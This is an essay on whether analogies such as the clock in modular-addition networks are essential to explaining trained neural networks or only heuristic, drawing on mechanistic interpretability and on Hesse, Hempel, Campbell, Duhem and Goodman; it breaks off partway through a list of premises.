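# Analogy in explanations of trained neural networks: essential, or only a heuristic?

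## What it means to explain a trained network by a familiar mechanism

Engineers choose the general form of an artificial neural network, but nobody writes out its behaviour line by line. Instead, a training procedure adjusts thousands or billions of numbers inside it until the outputs are good. People who want to know how the trained network works often compare it with something they already understand. For example, a researcher may say that a small network adds numbers the way a clock hand turns. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces this idea with a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours. The meeting ends at 1 because the hours are spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, and adding hours means adding their angles.

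Anyone with a trained network's file can print its weights and, with enough patience, work out by hand its answer to any sum. Comparing the network to a clock adds no information to the weights, but it gives a rule short enough to hold in mind. The networks of Zhong and colleagues add numbers modulo 59, as if on a dial with 59 marks, and one rule covers all 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. The rule also supports predictions about cases nobody has tried. If the network stores numbers as angles, turning one of those angles by one mark should change the answer by one. The weights imply the same prediction, but nobody could see it by reading them.

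The clock may be part of the explanation, or it may be only a heuristic that helps people find or teach the explanation and is no longer needed once someone has written down the trigonometry. The question matters to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of trained networks, because such comparisons are common throughout the field. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative and more dependent on human judgement than on compact mathematical laws.

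### Inside a trained network

A network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each made of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called a bias, and puts the total through a simple function, often ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. The outputs of a layer's neurons are its activations. The weights and biases, called the network's parameters, stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with each input. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times, and nobody decides what a particular neuron is for.

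Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) shows how a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to that vector, and a final step converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

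Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a head processing the phrase "A scared, winged creature". At "creature" the head computes a vector called a query, and at each earlier token it computes a key and a value. It compares the query with every key, turns the scores into weights $a_i$ that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_i a_i v_i$, to the vector for "creature". If training has produced a head whose queries match the keys of adjectives, "scared" and "winged" get high weights, and "fly" becomes a likelier next word than "stroll". Layers of ordinary neurons sit between the attention layers and process each token's vector separately.

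A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network represents in its activations. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look instead for features in directions, which are particular mixtures of many neurons' activations. Beckmann and Queloz describe a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes strongly active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or when the model receives a picture of it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" for both the bridge and the direction; philosophers call the bridge the content and the direction the vehicle. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation. Keller and Eisenmann report that when a user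 asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the circuit leads from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

A direction may correlate with the Golden Gate Bridge's appearance in the input without the model using that direction. Researchers test whether the model uses it by intervening, which means deliberately changing the network's internal activity. When Anthropic's researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge.

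Two kinds of intervention are very common. In ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. In patching, she replaces the activation with the one the component produced on a different input, reruns the model and compares the outputs. (Usage varies, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts patching as a kind of ablation.) *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument for patching, that zeros and averages can push a network too far from any state it would normally reach.

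The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose a model answers "Austin" to a question about Dallas and "Sacramento" to the same question about Oakland. If putting one component's Oakland activation into the Dallas run makes "Austin" disappear, the component was necessary for that answer. If putting its Dallas activation into the Oakland run brings "Austin" back, the component was sufficient to restore it. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), these tests are not symmetric. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that verdicts on a circuit depend on other such choices too, so a report that an intervention "confirmed" a mechanism means little unless it describes the intervention in detail.

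### Source, target and Hesse's table

A mechanism is a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon, a definition Williams and colleagues take from the philosophy of science. A familiar mechanism is one that people understood before they studied the network. A comparison uses one system, its source, to help people understand another, its target.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set analogies out in two columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses her format for an argument Thomas Reid made in 1785. The entry uses Mars as its example, though Reid wrote about the other planets in general.

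| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
| --- | --- |
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| revolves on its axis | revolves on its axis |
| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | may support life (the inference) |

Each row is a horizontal relation, a likeness between an item on the left and an item on the right. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the properties of one system, most usefully as cause and effect. Reid's last row depends on these vertical relations. If having a moon and turning on an axis do nothing to make a planet habitable, then the four likenesses do not support that row, and more likenesses of the same kind would not either. Reid claimed only that life on other planets was "not unreasonable".

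John Maynard Keynes had earlier named the contents of such a table. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses, here the first four rows. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, which this table leaves out (Mars has thin air and no seas). The neutral analogy consists of the features not yet known to be shared (for Reid, life), which researchers can investigate.

The same scheme applies to the clock analogy. The positive analogy is that the network spaces numbers evenly around a circle, as a clock face does. The negative analogy is that the network has no moving hand and may use several circles at once. Whether it also adds the two numbers' angles belonged to the neutral analogy until researchers tested it, and the results differed between networks. Zhong and colleagues found some that place numbers on a circle but combine them by another procedure. *Arithmetic in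 the Wild* (2026) reports that a Llama model uses base-ten addition even for questions about hours.

Hesse also distinguished formal from material analogy. A formal analogy holds when two systems obey laws of the same form. Current in a wire follows $\Delta v = iR$ and an ideal fluid in a pipe follows $\Delta p = \dot{V}k$, so voltage difference corresponds to pressure difference and current to flow. A material analogy rests on shared properties or causal relations that people can recognise before any common theory exists. People saw the likeness between echoes and reflections, for example, long before they had detailed theories of sound and light. A clock and a network have little recognisably in common without the mathematics, so the comparison between them rests mostly on form. But shared form alone is weak grounds for expecting other similarities. In an example from Peter Achinstein,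 repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "has the same colour as" applied to swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" applied to line segments, but the fact that swans gather in groups gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

### Three families of source

Researchers draw on three broad families of source when they explain networks.

- **Circuits and programs.** The network is like compiled software, and the researcher reverse-engineers it.
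- **Brains.** *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) presents mechanistic interpretability as resting on an analogy between AI and the human brain.
- **Engines**, meaning machines that search, optimise or simulate. Keller and Eisenmann, for instance, cite evidence that transformers optimise intermediate objectives on the way to predicting text.

The most explicit statement of the comparison with programs is Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022). Its two-column table matches a network's parameters to a program's binary code, the architecture to the processor, the activations to memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. Olah used the table to explain why the parameters alone are not enough to understand a network. A weight means nothing until somebody knows what the activations at its two ends represent, just as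 a line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. The negative analogy, meaning the respects in which networks and programs differ, creates a practical problem, because programs usually keep one thing in one place in memory and many neurons do not work like that.

### Four roles, and four meanings of "essential"

An analogy can help someone find an explanation, serve as evidence for it, form part of its content, or help people understand it. People who disagree about whether the clock analogy is essential may be thinking of different roles.

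Analogies can guide discovery. In his note, Olah reasoned from the importance of variables in programs to the view that finding interpretable features is arguably the central task of the field. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) likewise tests three language models for the clock mechanism described in earlier work on small networks. Calling an analogy essential in this sense is a historical claim that without it, researchers would have found the mechanism much later or not at all. An analogy need not be right to help discovery. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched spectral lines for harmonic patterns. Quantum theory eventually explained the lines in an entirely different way, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the new discoveries emerged against expectations shaped by the old comparison.

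The same entry gives a good example of analogy used as evidence. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that meperidine made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect he knew only from morphine, and conjectured, correctly, that it might relieve pain too. Before the trials, the similarity was modest support for his conjecture, and it would have been essential if no better evidence had been available. Archaeologists sometimes have no better evidence. Potters in Peru today mark their pots to show who owns them, and this may be the only reason to think the marks on ancient Moche pots served the same purpose. Interpretability researchers can get better evidence, because they can read and change every activation in a network whose weights they have.

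The physicist N. R. Campbell treated analogy as something close to evidence. He called it "essential" to Fourier's theory of heat conduction because he thought only the analogy distinguished that theory from the many others that might explain the same laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a weaker thesis, that an acceptable analogy is a defeasible reason to take a theory seriously.

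An analogy is essential to the content of an explanation if removing the familiar system it draws on would remove something true about the network. The clock seems to fail this test. The explanation can write each number $t$ as the pair $(\cos wt, \sin wt)$, with $w$ a fixed step size, and state the identities that give the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$. It then makes all the same predictions without mentioning a clock. A defender of the analogy can answer that the network contains no angles either, only activations, and that trigonometry is itself a familiar system used to describe them. An opponent can say that the clock and the network are two instances of one procedure, so the clock is an example of that procedure and the comparison adds nothing more to the explanation. Measurements on the network are not enough by themselves to decide between these descriptions.

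Whether an explanation is understood depends on the reader. Beckmann and Queloz retell a story by Li, one of the researchers who built Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. In the story, a crow outside the window hears two friends call out their moves and starts to call legal moves itself. The friends find seeds on its perch, laid out in a grid that matches the board. When they rearrange some of the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position. The seeds stand for the model's activations, and rearranging them stands for intervening on those activations. Crows are not part of the theory of Othello-GPT, but many readers will follow the experiment more easily from the story than from an account of 64 classifiers trained on activation vectors. Such a story would be essential if some group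 of people could not understand the explanation without it or something like it, and whether they could may differ between mathematicians and everyone else.

So an analogy can be unnecessary to the content of an explanation and still be necessary for people to discover or understand it. Sines and cosines may replace the clock in the written explanation without losing any content, even if nobody would have looked for circles without the clock and most readers still need it to follow the explanation.

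### Which evidence bears on which role

Philosophical argument bears mainly on content, because we can use it to examine whether restating an explanation without the source of the analogy leaves anything out. It cannot establish how researchers came up with an idea or what readers can follow. Formal results bear on both content and evidence. A theorem can establish when the parts of a network match the variables of an algorithm, and whether a different algorithm would match them equally well. If one would, a good fit with the clock is weaker support for the clock than it seems.

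Interventions on networks, small or large, test the neutral analogy one correspondence at a time. Their results bear on the evidence for an explanation and on how much of the source belongs in its content. Comparisons between networks and brains do the same when the source comes from neuroscience. A successful patching experiment does not settle whether the experimenter needed the clock analogy to think of it.

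Whether researchers need an analogy to find a mechanism is a question for the history of particular findings, and the most telling cases would be mechanisms that somebody found with no familiar one in mind. Zhong and colleagues come close. They found a procedure that nobody had described before and named it after a pizza, but they found it by noticing where the predictions of the clock failed. Evidence about comprehension has to come from people. An experimenter can give one group the comparison and another the plain account, then test what each can predict about the network.

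## The case that analogies can always be dropped

Physicists argued over the same question in the late nineteenth century about electricity, magnetism and light, which they found hard to picture. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, said in a lecture at Johns Hopkins University in 1884 that he was never satisfied until he had a mechanical model of a thing, meaning an arrangement of springs, wheels or fluids that behaves as the thing does. "If I can make a mechanical model I can understand it," he said. He admitted that, by this test, he did not understand the electromagnetic theory of light, although he greatly admired James Clerk Maxwell's mechanical model of one part of electromagnetism.

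Oliver Lodge filled a book with such models in 1889. He asked readers to think of electricity as a liquid that permeates everything and sits in a kind of jelly. Conductors were holes and pipes in the jelly, an electrical machine was a pump, and a discharge was the jelly bursting. He conceded that the real processes might still be unknown, but he thought readers would understand the subject better with this picture than with equations alone.

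The French physicist Pierre Duhem held, in *Physics and Metaphysics*, that a physical theory classifies experimental laws and teaches us nothing about the nature of the things that obey them. On this view, pulleys and pumps do not help, and Duhem complained that he had opened Lodge's book expecting reason and found himself in a factory. His essay *The English School and Physical Theories* (1893) considers two electrically charged bodies. A French or German physicist writes formulas for the force on a charged point anywhere around them, while an English physicist imagines elastic threads that stretch from one body to the other and pull them together as they shorten. Duhem reported that French readers often found the machine harder to follow than the theory it was supposed to simplify. He attributed this to national character, which is a poor explanation, but his observation is still a fair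 warning that a model helps only people who find it easier than the equations.

According to *Duhem on Maxwell*, Duhem objected to some mathematical devices, such as vector algebra, for the same reasons he objected to mechanical ones, so he was not simply defending mathematics against pictures. He wanted physicists to define the quantities in their equations, and he thought the English cared too little about what their symbols stood for.

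### The pipe and the wire

The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), asked what a mechanical model and the thing it represents actually have in common. Nobody claims that the current in a wire is a liquid in a pipe. Hempel's answer was, in effect, that they share only a formal analogy. For a liquid moving at moderate speed through a narrow round pipe, and for a current in a metal wire, the laws are

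$$V = c\,(p_1 - p_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I = k\,(v_1 - v_2).$$

Here $V$ is the volume of liquid that passes a given point each second, and $p_1 - p_2$ is the difference in pressure between the ends of the pipe. $I$ is the amount of charge that passes each second, and $v_1 - v_2$ is the voltage between the ends of the wire. If we replace each term in the first law with its counterpart, we get the second. Hempel called sets of laws that match in this way syntactically isomorphic, and he took the analogy to consist of this match. The match also extends to length. Both $c$ and $k$ are inversely proportional to it, so doubling the length of the pipe or wire halves the flow if the pressure difference or voltage stays the same.

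The match fails when we change the thickness. Written out in full, the laws are

$$V = \frac{\pi r_1^4}{8\,\sigma\, l_1}(p_1 - p_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I = \frac{\pi r_2^2}{\rho\, l_2}(v_1 - v_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the radii, $l_1$ and $l_2$ the lengths, $\sigma$ the viscosity of the liquid and $\rho$ the specific resistance of the metal. Doubling the radius multiplies the flow of liquid by $2^4 = 16$ but the current by only $2^2 = 4$. An engineer who relied on the pipe to predict what a thicker wire would do would expect four times too much current. (Liquid drags against the wall of a pipe and moves fastest in the middle, while a steady current spreads evenly through the wire.)

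For this reason Hempel regarded "a current is like a flow of liquid" as an incomplete sentence until the speaker names the laws that match.

Duhem approved of some analogies. He praised how Georg Ohm carried the laws of heat conduction over to electricity, and he valued cases in which two large theories share the same algebra. Hempel thought these analogies were of the same logical kind as the mechanical models with pulleys that Duhem despised. The mechanical models were just less precise and covered fewer phenomena. Kelvin, for example, needed different models of a molecule to represent the elasticity of crystals, the dispersion of light and the rotation of polarised light.

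### Hempel's argument

To explain an event, on Hempel's view, is to derive it from general laws together with the facts of the case. A copper rod grew longer because somebody heated it, and copper rods lengthen when heated. (Some laws are statistical and only make the event probable.) If this is what explanation is, the argument against analogy is short:

1. Suppose that someone wants to explain events in a new field by analogy with an old one.
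2. The analogy is a match in form between a set of laws $L_1$ in the old field and a set $L_2$ in the new one.
3. Nobody can establish that match without first having $L_2$.
4. But $L_2$, together with the facts of the case, is already enough to derive the events.
5. The derivation makes no use of $L_1$, so the explanation can do without the analogy.

Anyone who can show that Ohm's law has the same form as the law for pipes already knows Ohm's law, and can use it to calculate the current in the wire without thinking about water.

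On Duhem's account, Ohm got the laws of electrical conduction by transferring the laws of heat, not by finding them first and then noticing the resemblance, so step 3 should not be read as history. Hempel's point still holds, because guessing that two fields share a law is different from establishing that they do. Ohm could borrow the form of his law from heat, but he needed measurements on wires to show that they obey it.

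Rudolf Carnap shared Hempel's view. He wrote in 1939 that a model has "at best a heuristic value" and is not essential for applying a physical theory successfully (quoted in Abrantes 2004, *Models and the Dynamics of Theories*). A critic of the argument can deny step 2 and say that an analogy is more than a match in form, or deny that deriving an event from laws is all there is to explaining it.

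### Campbell's worthless theory

N. R. Campbell had already made the first objection in *Physics: The Elements* (1920), where he denied that physicists could discard an analogy once they had their theory. Without an analogy to known laws, he wrote, a theory would be "completely valueless and unworthy of the name". To prove this, he invented a theory that lacked only an analogy.

Campbell divided a theory into two parts. The hypothesis relates some theoretical quantities to one another, and the dictionary connects statements about those quantities with things that people can measure. His invented theory explains why the electrical resistance of a piece of pure metal is proportional to its absolute temperature. In the hypothesis there are four quantities. Two of them, $a$ and $b$, never change, and the other two, $c$ and $d$, are always equal. The dictionary gives the resistance as $R = (c^2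 + d^2)\,a$ and the temperature as $T = cd/b$. Since $c = d$,

$$\frac{R}{T} = \frac{(c^2 + d^2)\,a}{cd/b} = \frac{2c^2 a}{c^2/b} = 2ab,$$

which is constant. The law follows with full logical rigour, and the theory is obviously absurd. Campbell said that if deduction were all we required, a schoolboy could solve in a day problems on which generations had laboured in vain. He concluded that the theory was worthless because it showed no analogy to any known law.

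Hempel agreed that Campbell's theory was worthless, but he blamed its lack of testable consequences beyond the one law Campbell built it to produce, rather than its lack of an analogy. A good theory shows that a law is one aspect of a wider regularity, so it also implies other laws that experimenters can check.

To support this, Hempel built a theory that does have an analogy. Its hypothesis is

$$c = k_1\,\frac{a}{b}, \qquad d = k_2\,\frac{b}{a},$$

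with $k_1$ and $k_2$ constant. In its dictionary, $c$ is the resistance of the metal and $d$ is one divided by its absolute temperature. Multiplying the two equations gives $R/T = k_1 k_2$, which is the same law again. This time both equations have the form of a known law, since Ohm's law also makes one quantity equal to a second divided by a third. The new theory is as useless as the old one, and for the same reason.

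The counterexample shows that having an analogy is not enough to make a theory good, but this does not refute Campbell's claim that a good theory must have one. Hempel argued against that claim using his rival diagnosis and the history of physics. In Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom, electrons circle the nucleus without radiating energy, which classical electrodynamics forbids. Later quantum theory moved even further from the known laws and explained and predicted more.

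Hempel may also have misread Campbell. Abrantes objects that Hempel reduces Campbell's analogy to shared form, whereas Campbell thought that the meaning of a theory includes the ideas it calls to mind. His best example was the theory that a gas consists of small elastic bodies flying about in a box. At first the theory treated the molecules as infinitely small. When this disagreed with measurements of the viscosity of gases, physicists gave the molecules a size. Campbell did not count this change as evidence against the theory, because anyone who had been thinking of elastic balls would expect them to have a size. On this reading, Campbell could have dismissed Hempel's counterexample because its equations, though they look like Ohm's law, do not suggest what to try next.

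Hempel replied that an analogy, which Campbell himself had called "a function of the contemplating mind", is too subjective to be an indispensable part of an objective theory. Also, once written down, the revised theory of gases implies its results about viscosity whether or not the reader thinks of balls. Hesse later tried to defend Campbell's idea by arguing that some analogies give scientists a reason to expect one extension of a theory rather than another.

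Campbell's position was also less sweeping than his slogans. The encyclopedia entry *Campbell, Norman Robert (1880–1949)* reports that he gave analogy a more central role in non-mathematical theories than in mathematical ones, where simplicity and elegance could partly take its place. This matters for networks because the trigonometry a network uses to add is closer to his mathematical theories than to the kinetic theory's picture of a gas as moving balls.

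### Familiarity is neither necessary nor sufficient

A defender of analogy might attack Hempel's account of explanation instead. Hempel quotes the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that to explain a situation is to reduce it to elements so familiar that "our curiosity rests". If Bridgman is right, a derivation from unfamiliar laws explains nothing until someone connects it to what people already know.

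Hempel argued first that explanations do not need to be familiar. Familiarity varies from person to person, but science aims to show objective relationships, which do not. Scientists also work hard to explain things everybody has known since childhood, such as tides, thunder and the blue of the sky. Even the darkness of the night sky needs explaining, because, as the astronomer Heinrich Olbers pointed out in 1826, the whole sky should be bright day and night if stars were spread evenly through an unchanging universe. Hempel cited the expansion of the universe as the answer, though cosmologists now give more weight to its finite age. Either explanation accounts for something familiar by something much less familiar.

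Familiarity is not enough either. During the Second World War, people assumed that intellectuals were less stable, so they expected better educated American soldiers to show more psychoneurotic symptoms than others. Researchers found the opposite. A familiar image can also fail because it has no definite consequences. Some writers explained telepathy by saying that human minds are joined by a common subconscious, like islands that look separate but are joined under the sea. Nobody can work out from this image when telepathy should occur or what would count against it. Hempel said the same of the "vital forces" that some biologists used to explain living things. Gravity is just as invisible, but Newton's laws imply how a planet will move. "Familiarity breeds content, but no insight," Hempel wrote of such cases. Psychologists can study whether readers feel they have understood an explanation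 without learning whether it is true.

### What Hempel allowed

Hempel did not think analogies were useless, and he gave them credit in three areas.

- **Economy.** Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that gravity, electricity and magnetism all involve forces that fall off with the square of the distance, so he worked out one mathematical theory for all of them. An engineer designing a large system of water pumps can try out designs on a small, cheap electrical circuit.
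- **Ease of grasp.** A parallel with familiar laws can help people take in new ones.
- **Discovery.** Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow compared voluntary movement to a machine that corrects itself by feedback. Since such machines can break down into wild oscillations, they wondered whether people could too, and found that patients with a condition called purpose tremor overshoot when they reach for an object and then swing back and forth uncontrollably.

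He also described how analogy can be used in argument. Stéphane Leduc grew chemical structures that looked strikingly like plants. These could refute the claim that no purely physical system can grow or take in nourishment, but they did not explain how real plants grow, because Leduc had not shown that the same laws governed both.

Hempel accepted that analogies help people discover and understand explanations, but denied that they are part of a finished explanation.

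### The argument applied to a trained network

For a trained network, Hempel's third step seems to require no work. A physicist has to discover the laws of electricity, but the weights in a network's file already fix its output for every possible input.

When a network that adds modulo 59 receives 50 and 20, we can calculate from its weights that it will answer 11. This calculation derives the answer from general rules and particular facts, without using the clock analogy. On a literal reading of Hempel's account, it explains why the network answered 11.

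Few people would accept this calculation as an explanation of how the network adds, because we could do the same calculation for a network that had learned nothing and gave random answers. It also does not help us assess the clock analogy, because a long list of multiplications does not match the rule "add the angles" term by term. The laws that might match the clock's are at a higher level and are not written in the file.

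Hempel rejected Campbell's invented theory because it covered only one law, and a network's weights fall short by a similar standard. They cover a great many cases, but we can't use them to explain a second network that learned the same task from a different random start, because almost all of its weights will be different. A description in terms of angles may be true of both networks. To find laws that cover more than one network, we have to discover a higher-level description like this.

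Such a description has the two parts that Campbell gave to a theory. The hypothesis is the trigonometry that can replace the clock, in which the numbers $a$ and $b$ combine by rules such as

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb.$$

The dictionary specifies which directions in the network's activations represent these quantities. Researchers can therefore change the activation that is supposed to represent $\cos wa$ and check whether the network's answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. Without the dictionary, the hypothesis would be a fact about trigonometry that holds whatever the network does, and Duhem would have been right to ask what the symbols stood for.

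There is no clock in the trigonometry, and we can define its circle without one too, as the set of points whose squared coordinates add up to a fixed total. The task is also circular, since counting up modulo 59 takes us from 58 back to 0. So even someone who had never seen a clock could write the description.

Hempel distinguished models that serve only as analogies from theories meant to describe what exists. Kelvin modelled a molecule as nested metal spheres joined by springs, but he did not claim that molecules contain springs, so it would have been pointless to ask him for evidence of them. The theory that gases consist of moving molecules includes claims about how many molecules there are and how fast they move, and we can reasonably ask for evidence of those. Saying that a network is like a clock resembles Kelvin's model, whereas saying that it stores numbers as cosines and sines resembles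 the theory of gases.

A term borrowed from another subject can be defined without referring to that subject. "Current" is a word for moving water, yet Hempel could define electric current without mentioning water, as the charge that passes a point in the wire each second. Similarly, "attention" sounds like something a person does, but in a transformer it means a weighted sum with an explicit formula.

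Words such as "search" or "plan" are harder to drop. Suppose someone says a game-playing network searches for good moves. If she can specify which activations hold the possible moves, which hold a score for each, and how the network picks the best, she can delete the word "search" and lose nothing. If she cannot specify anything of the kind, her account is like the appeals to vital forces. It does not yet explain anything, so the analogy cannot be essential to the explanation. Hempel's view that analogies can be dropped therefore holds in both cases.

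In practice a researcher is often somewhere between these two positions. She may have found activations that hold the possible moves but no scores. Calling the process a search then gives her a reason to look for scores, but it also commits her to more than she has shown. Abrantes reports Kenneth Schaffner's argument that scientists cannot decide which experiments are relevant to a theory until its terms have a fairly precise meaning, which often comes from models and analogies. In his later work, Hempel accepted that theoretical terms depend partly on words people already understand, but he insisted that this was different from depending on an analogy. The researcher could follow Hempel by replacing "search" with the explicit guess that the network also computes a score for each move. She would then have to do the same for everything else she expects of a search, and she may not be able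 to list it all in advance.

Hempel's argument is therefore strongest for small networks whose mechanism researchers have already described in full. For larger networks, researchers have usually matched only some of an analogy's terms to parts of the network, and part of the hypothesis may still depend on a word like "search".

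## The case that analogy does more than suggest ideas

Hempel's argument starts with a theory whose laws are already known. But scientists spend much of their time on theories that fit a few phenomena and ought to cover more. Mary Hesse thought analogies help scientists extend such theories in a way that equations alone cannot.

### Extending a theory to new cases

Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) uses the likeness between the pitch of a sound and the colour of light as one of its examples. The equation $y = a \sin 2\pi f t$ describes the vibration in a pure musical tone. Listeners hear the amplitude $a$ as loudness and the frequency $f$ as pitch. Suppose a physicist finds the same equation useful for explaining how light reflects and bends, and now wants it to cover colour. Colour seems to vary in light much as pitch varies in sound, so the comparison gives her a reason to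 expect, before she can measure it, that red and blue light differ in frequency. The algebra alone gives her no such reason, because nothing in it connects $f$ with colour.

The general argument runs as follows:

1. A good theory predicts phenomena of other kinds than the ones it was built to fit.
2. To get such predictions, somebody has to extend the theory, either by adding a law or by connecting one of its symbols with a new observable property.
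3. The equations are compatible with many extensions and favour none of them.
4. An analogy favours the extensions that carry over something from the neutral analogy, the features not yet known to be shared.
5. So scientists who use the analogy have reasons that the equations alone do not supply.

A follower of Duhem can answer that the physicist might have tried connecting $f$ with colour anyway, along with brightness and direction, and that experiments would have decided among them. In that case the analogy affects only the order in which she tests these connections, and it may be a bad order. The same comparison with sound led physicists to expect that light needs a medium to carry it. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, counts this medium, the ether, among the famous failures of analogy, together with the idea that heat is a conserved substance because it flows like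 a fluid.

Hesse claimed only that an analogy can make one extension of a theory more reasonable than another. Nobody can try every possible extension, because there are endlessly many, so even a fallible reason for preferring some is useful. But she also had to show that the preference is rational and more than a habit of mind. Norton reports that Hesse looked for grounds in the theories of evidence of her day, with largely negative results.

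The clock analogy works in the way she described. Once researchers have found that a network places numbers on a circle, thinking of a clock gives them a reason to look first for a step that adds the numbers' angles. A mathematician who knows the identities for $\cos w(a+b)$ would probably look for that step too, so in this case the identities are just as good as the clock at suggesting what to try.

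### Hesse's conditions

Hesse did not think that every likeness supports a prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she set three conditions for a good analogical argument:

1. The source and the target share some observable properties, so that there is a material analogy between them as well as a formal one.
2. In the source, the shared properties are causally connected with the property to be inferred, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection holds in the target.
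3. Nobody has shown that the target lacks the essential properties and causal relations of the source.

She insisted on the first condition because she thought shared form was useless for prediction. Mathieu's equation describes both an elliptical membrane and an acrobat keeping his balance, but the corresponding terms have nothing else in common, so she saw no way to learn about acrobats by studying membranes.

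All three conditions are too strict. The first would exclude every analogy in mathematics. Norton adds that accepting it means disparaging the fruitful comparison between Newton's gravity and the electrostatic force, which rests on a shared field law. Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning violates the second. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He concluded that pointed rods would probably attract lightning as well, though he knew of no causal connection between those properties and attraction to points. In the third condition, what counts as essential depends on what we want to infer. A rectangle and a box differ in many basic ways, yet some results about rectangles are a good guide to boxes.

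If we kept the first condition, the clock analogy could not support any prediction about a network, because nobody can see a dial in a list of activations until someone has worked out the cosines. Comparisons with brains may do better, and the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has used Hesse's work to assess them. Physics gives us some reason to drop the first condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Doreen Fraser studied methods that physicists carried between the statistical theory of matter and quantum field theory. She found substantial physical differences between the two subjects and concluded that the reasoning relied entirely on shared form.

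### Learning from cases that differ

Hesse had another argument, which is more general. Hesse, in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* (1964), examined Carnap's logic of induction, which gives every hypothesis a degree of confirmation between 0 and 1. Suppose that object $a$ has properties $P_1$ and $P_2$, and that $b$ has $P_1$. The confirmation that $b$ also has $P_2$ is

$$\frac{\lambda/4 + 1}{\lambda/2 + 1},$$

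where $\lambda$ sets how slowly evidence outweighs the reasoner's starting assumptions. If $\lambda = 4$, the value is 2/3. Without any evidence it would be 1/2, so the likeness has helped.

Hesse showed that if we also know of one difference, a third property that $a$ has and $b$ lacks, the value drops back to exactly 1/2, the same as if $a$ had never been observed. It stays there however many other properties the two objects share.

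This is a serious fault, because any two objects differ in some way. Someone who used all her evidence, as Carnap required, would never learn anything from one case about another. She could ignore differences she knew to be causally irrelevant, but she would have learned this from earlier cases, which also differed from one another. Hesse concluded that a logic of induction can apply to the real world only if it lets likenesses raise confirmation despite differences. She also showed that a later version of Carnap's system does this, at least for the simple languages she considered.

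Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, doubts that this line of work has succeeded. The later systems need a numerical measure of how similar two properties are, and the choice of measure looks arbitrary. He prefers a view he finds in Keynes, that a new instance is valuable only because it differs from the old ones and so helps to rule out circumstances that might have mattered. On Pietsch's account, a prediction carries over from source to target if the differences between them are causally irrelevant to what we are predicting. This is why tests of a drug on mice can be good evidence about people. He treats Kepler's comparison between sunlight and the force that moves the planets differently, because Kepler was using it to develop a theory. Pietsch agrees that analogies of this kind are mostly heuristic.

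Hesse's argument makes it hard to dismiss all analogical inference as guesswork. But it supports inferences from one network to another better than inferences from a clock to a network, because two networks trained on the same task are far more similar to each other than either is to a clock.

### Which words may we extend?

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that likeness alone cannot determine what we should predict. Every emerald examined so far is green, so we expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same form of inference from the same evidence would lead us to expect emeralds examined after that date to be blue.

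Goodman called a predicate projectible if we may extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones. He judged this by the predicate's history. People have long used "green" successfully in predictions, so it is well entrenched, and "grue" is not. But new scientific terms have no history either. Goodman let a new predicate inherit some entrenchment from related older ones, though only in limited ways.

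Roper (1982), in *Models and lawlikeness*, asked whether analogical models are ever essential to explanation and confirmation or are at most heuristic, and argued that they are sometimes essential. He proposed to amend Goodman's theory so that new predicates could acquire entrenchment more easily. Under certain conditions, he claimed, an analogical model can pass it on to them from well-established ones. The argument then needs four premises:

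1. Evidence supports a generalisation only if its predicates are projectible.
2. Whether they are projectible depends on entrenchment.
3. A new theory may need predicates that have none of their own.
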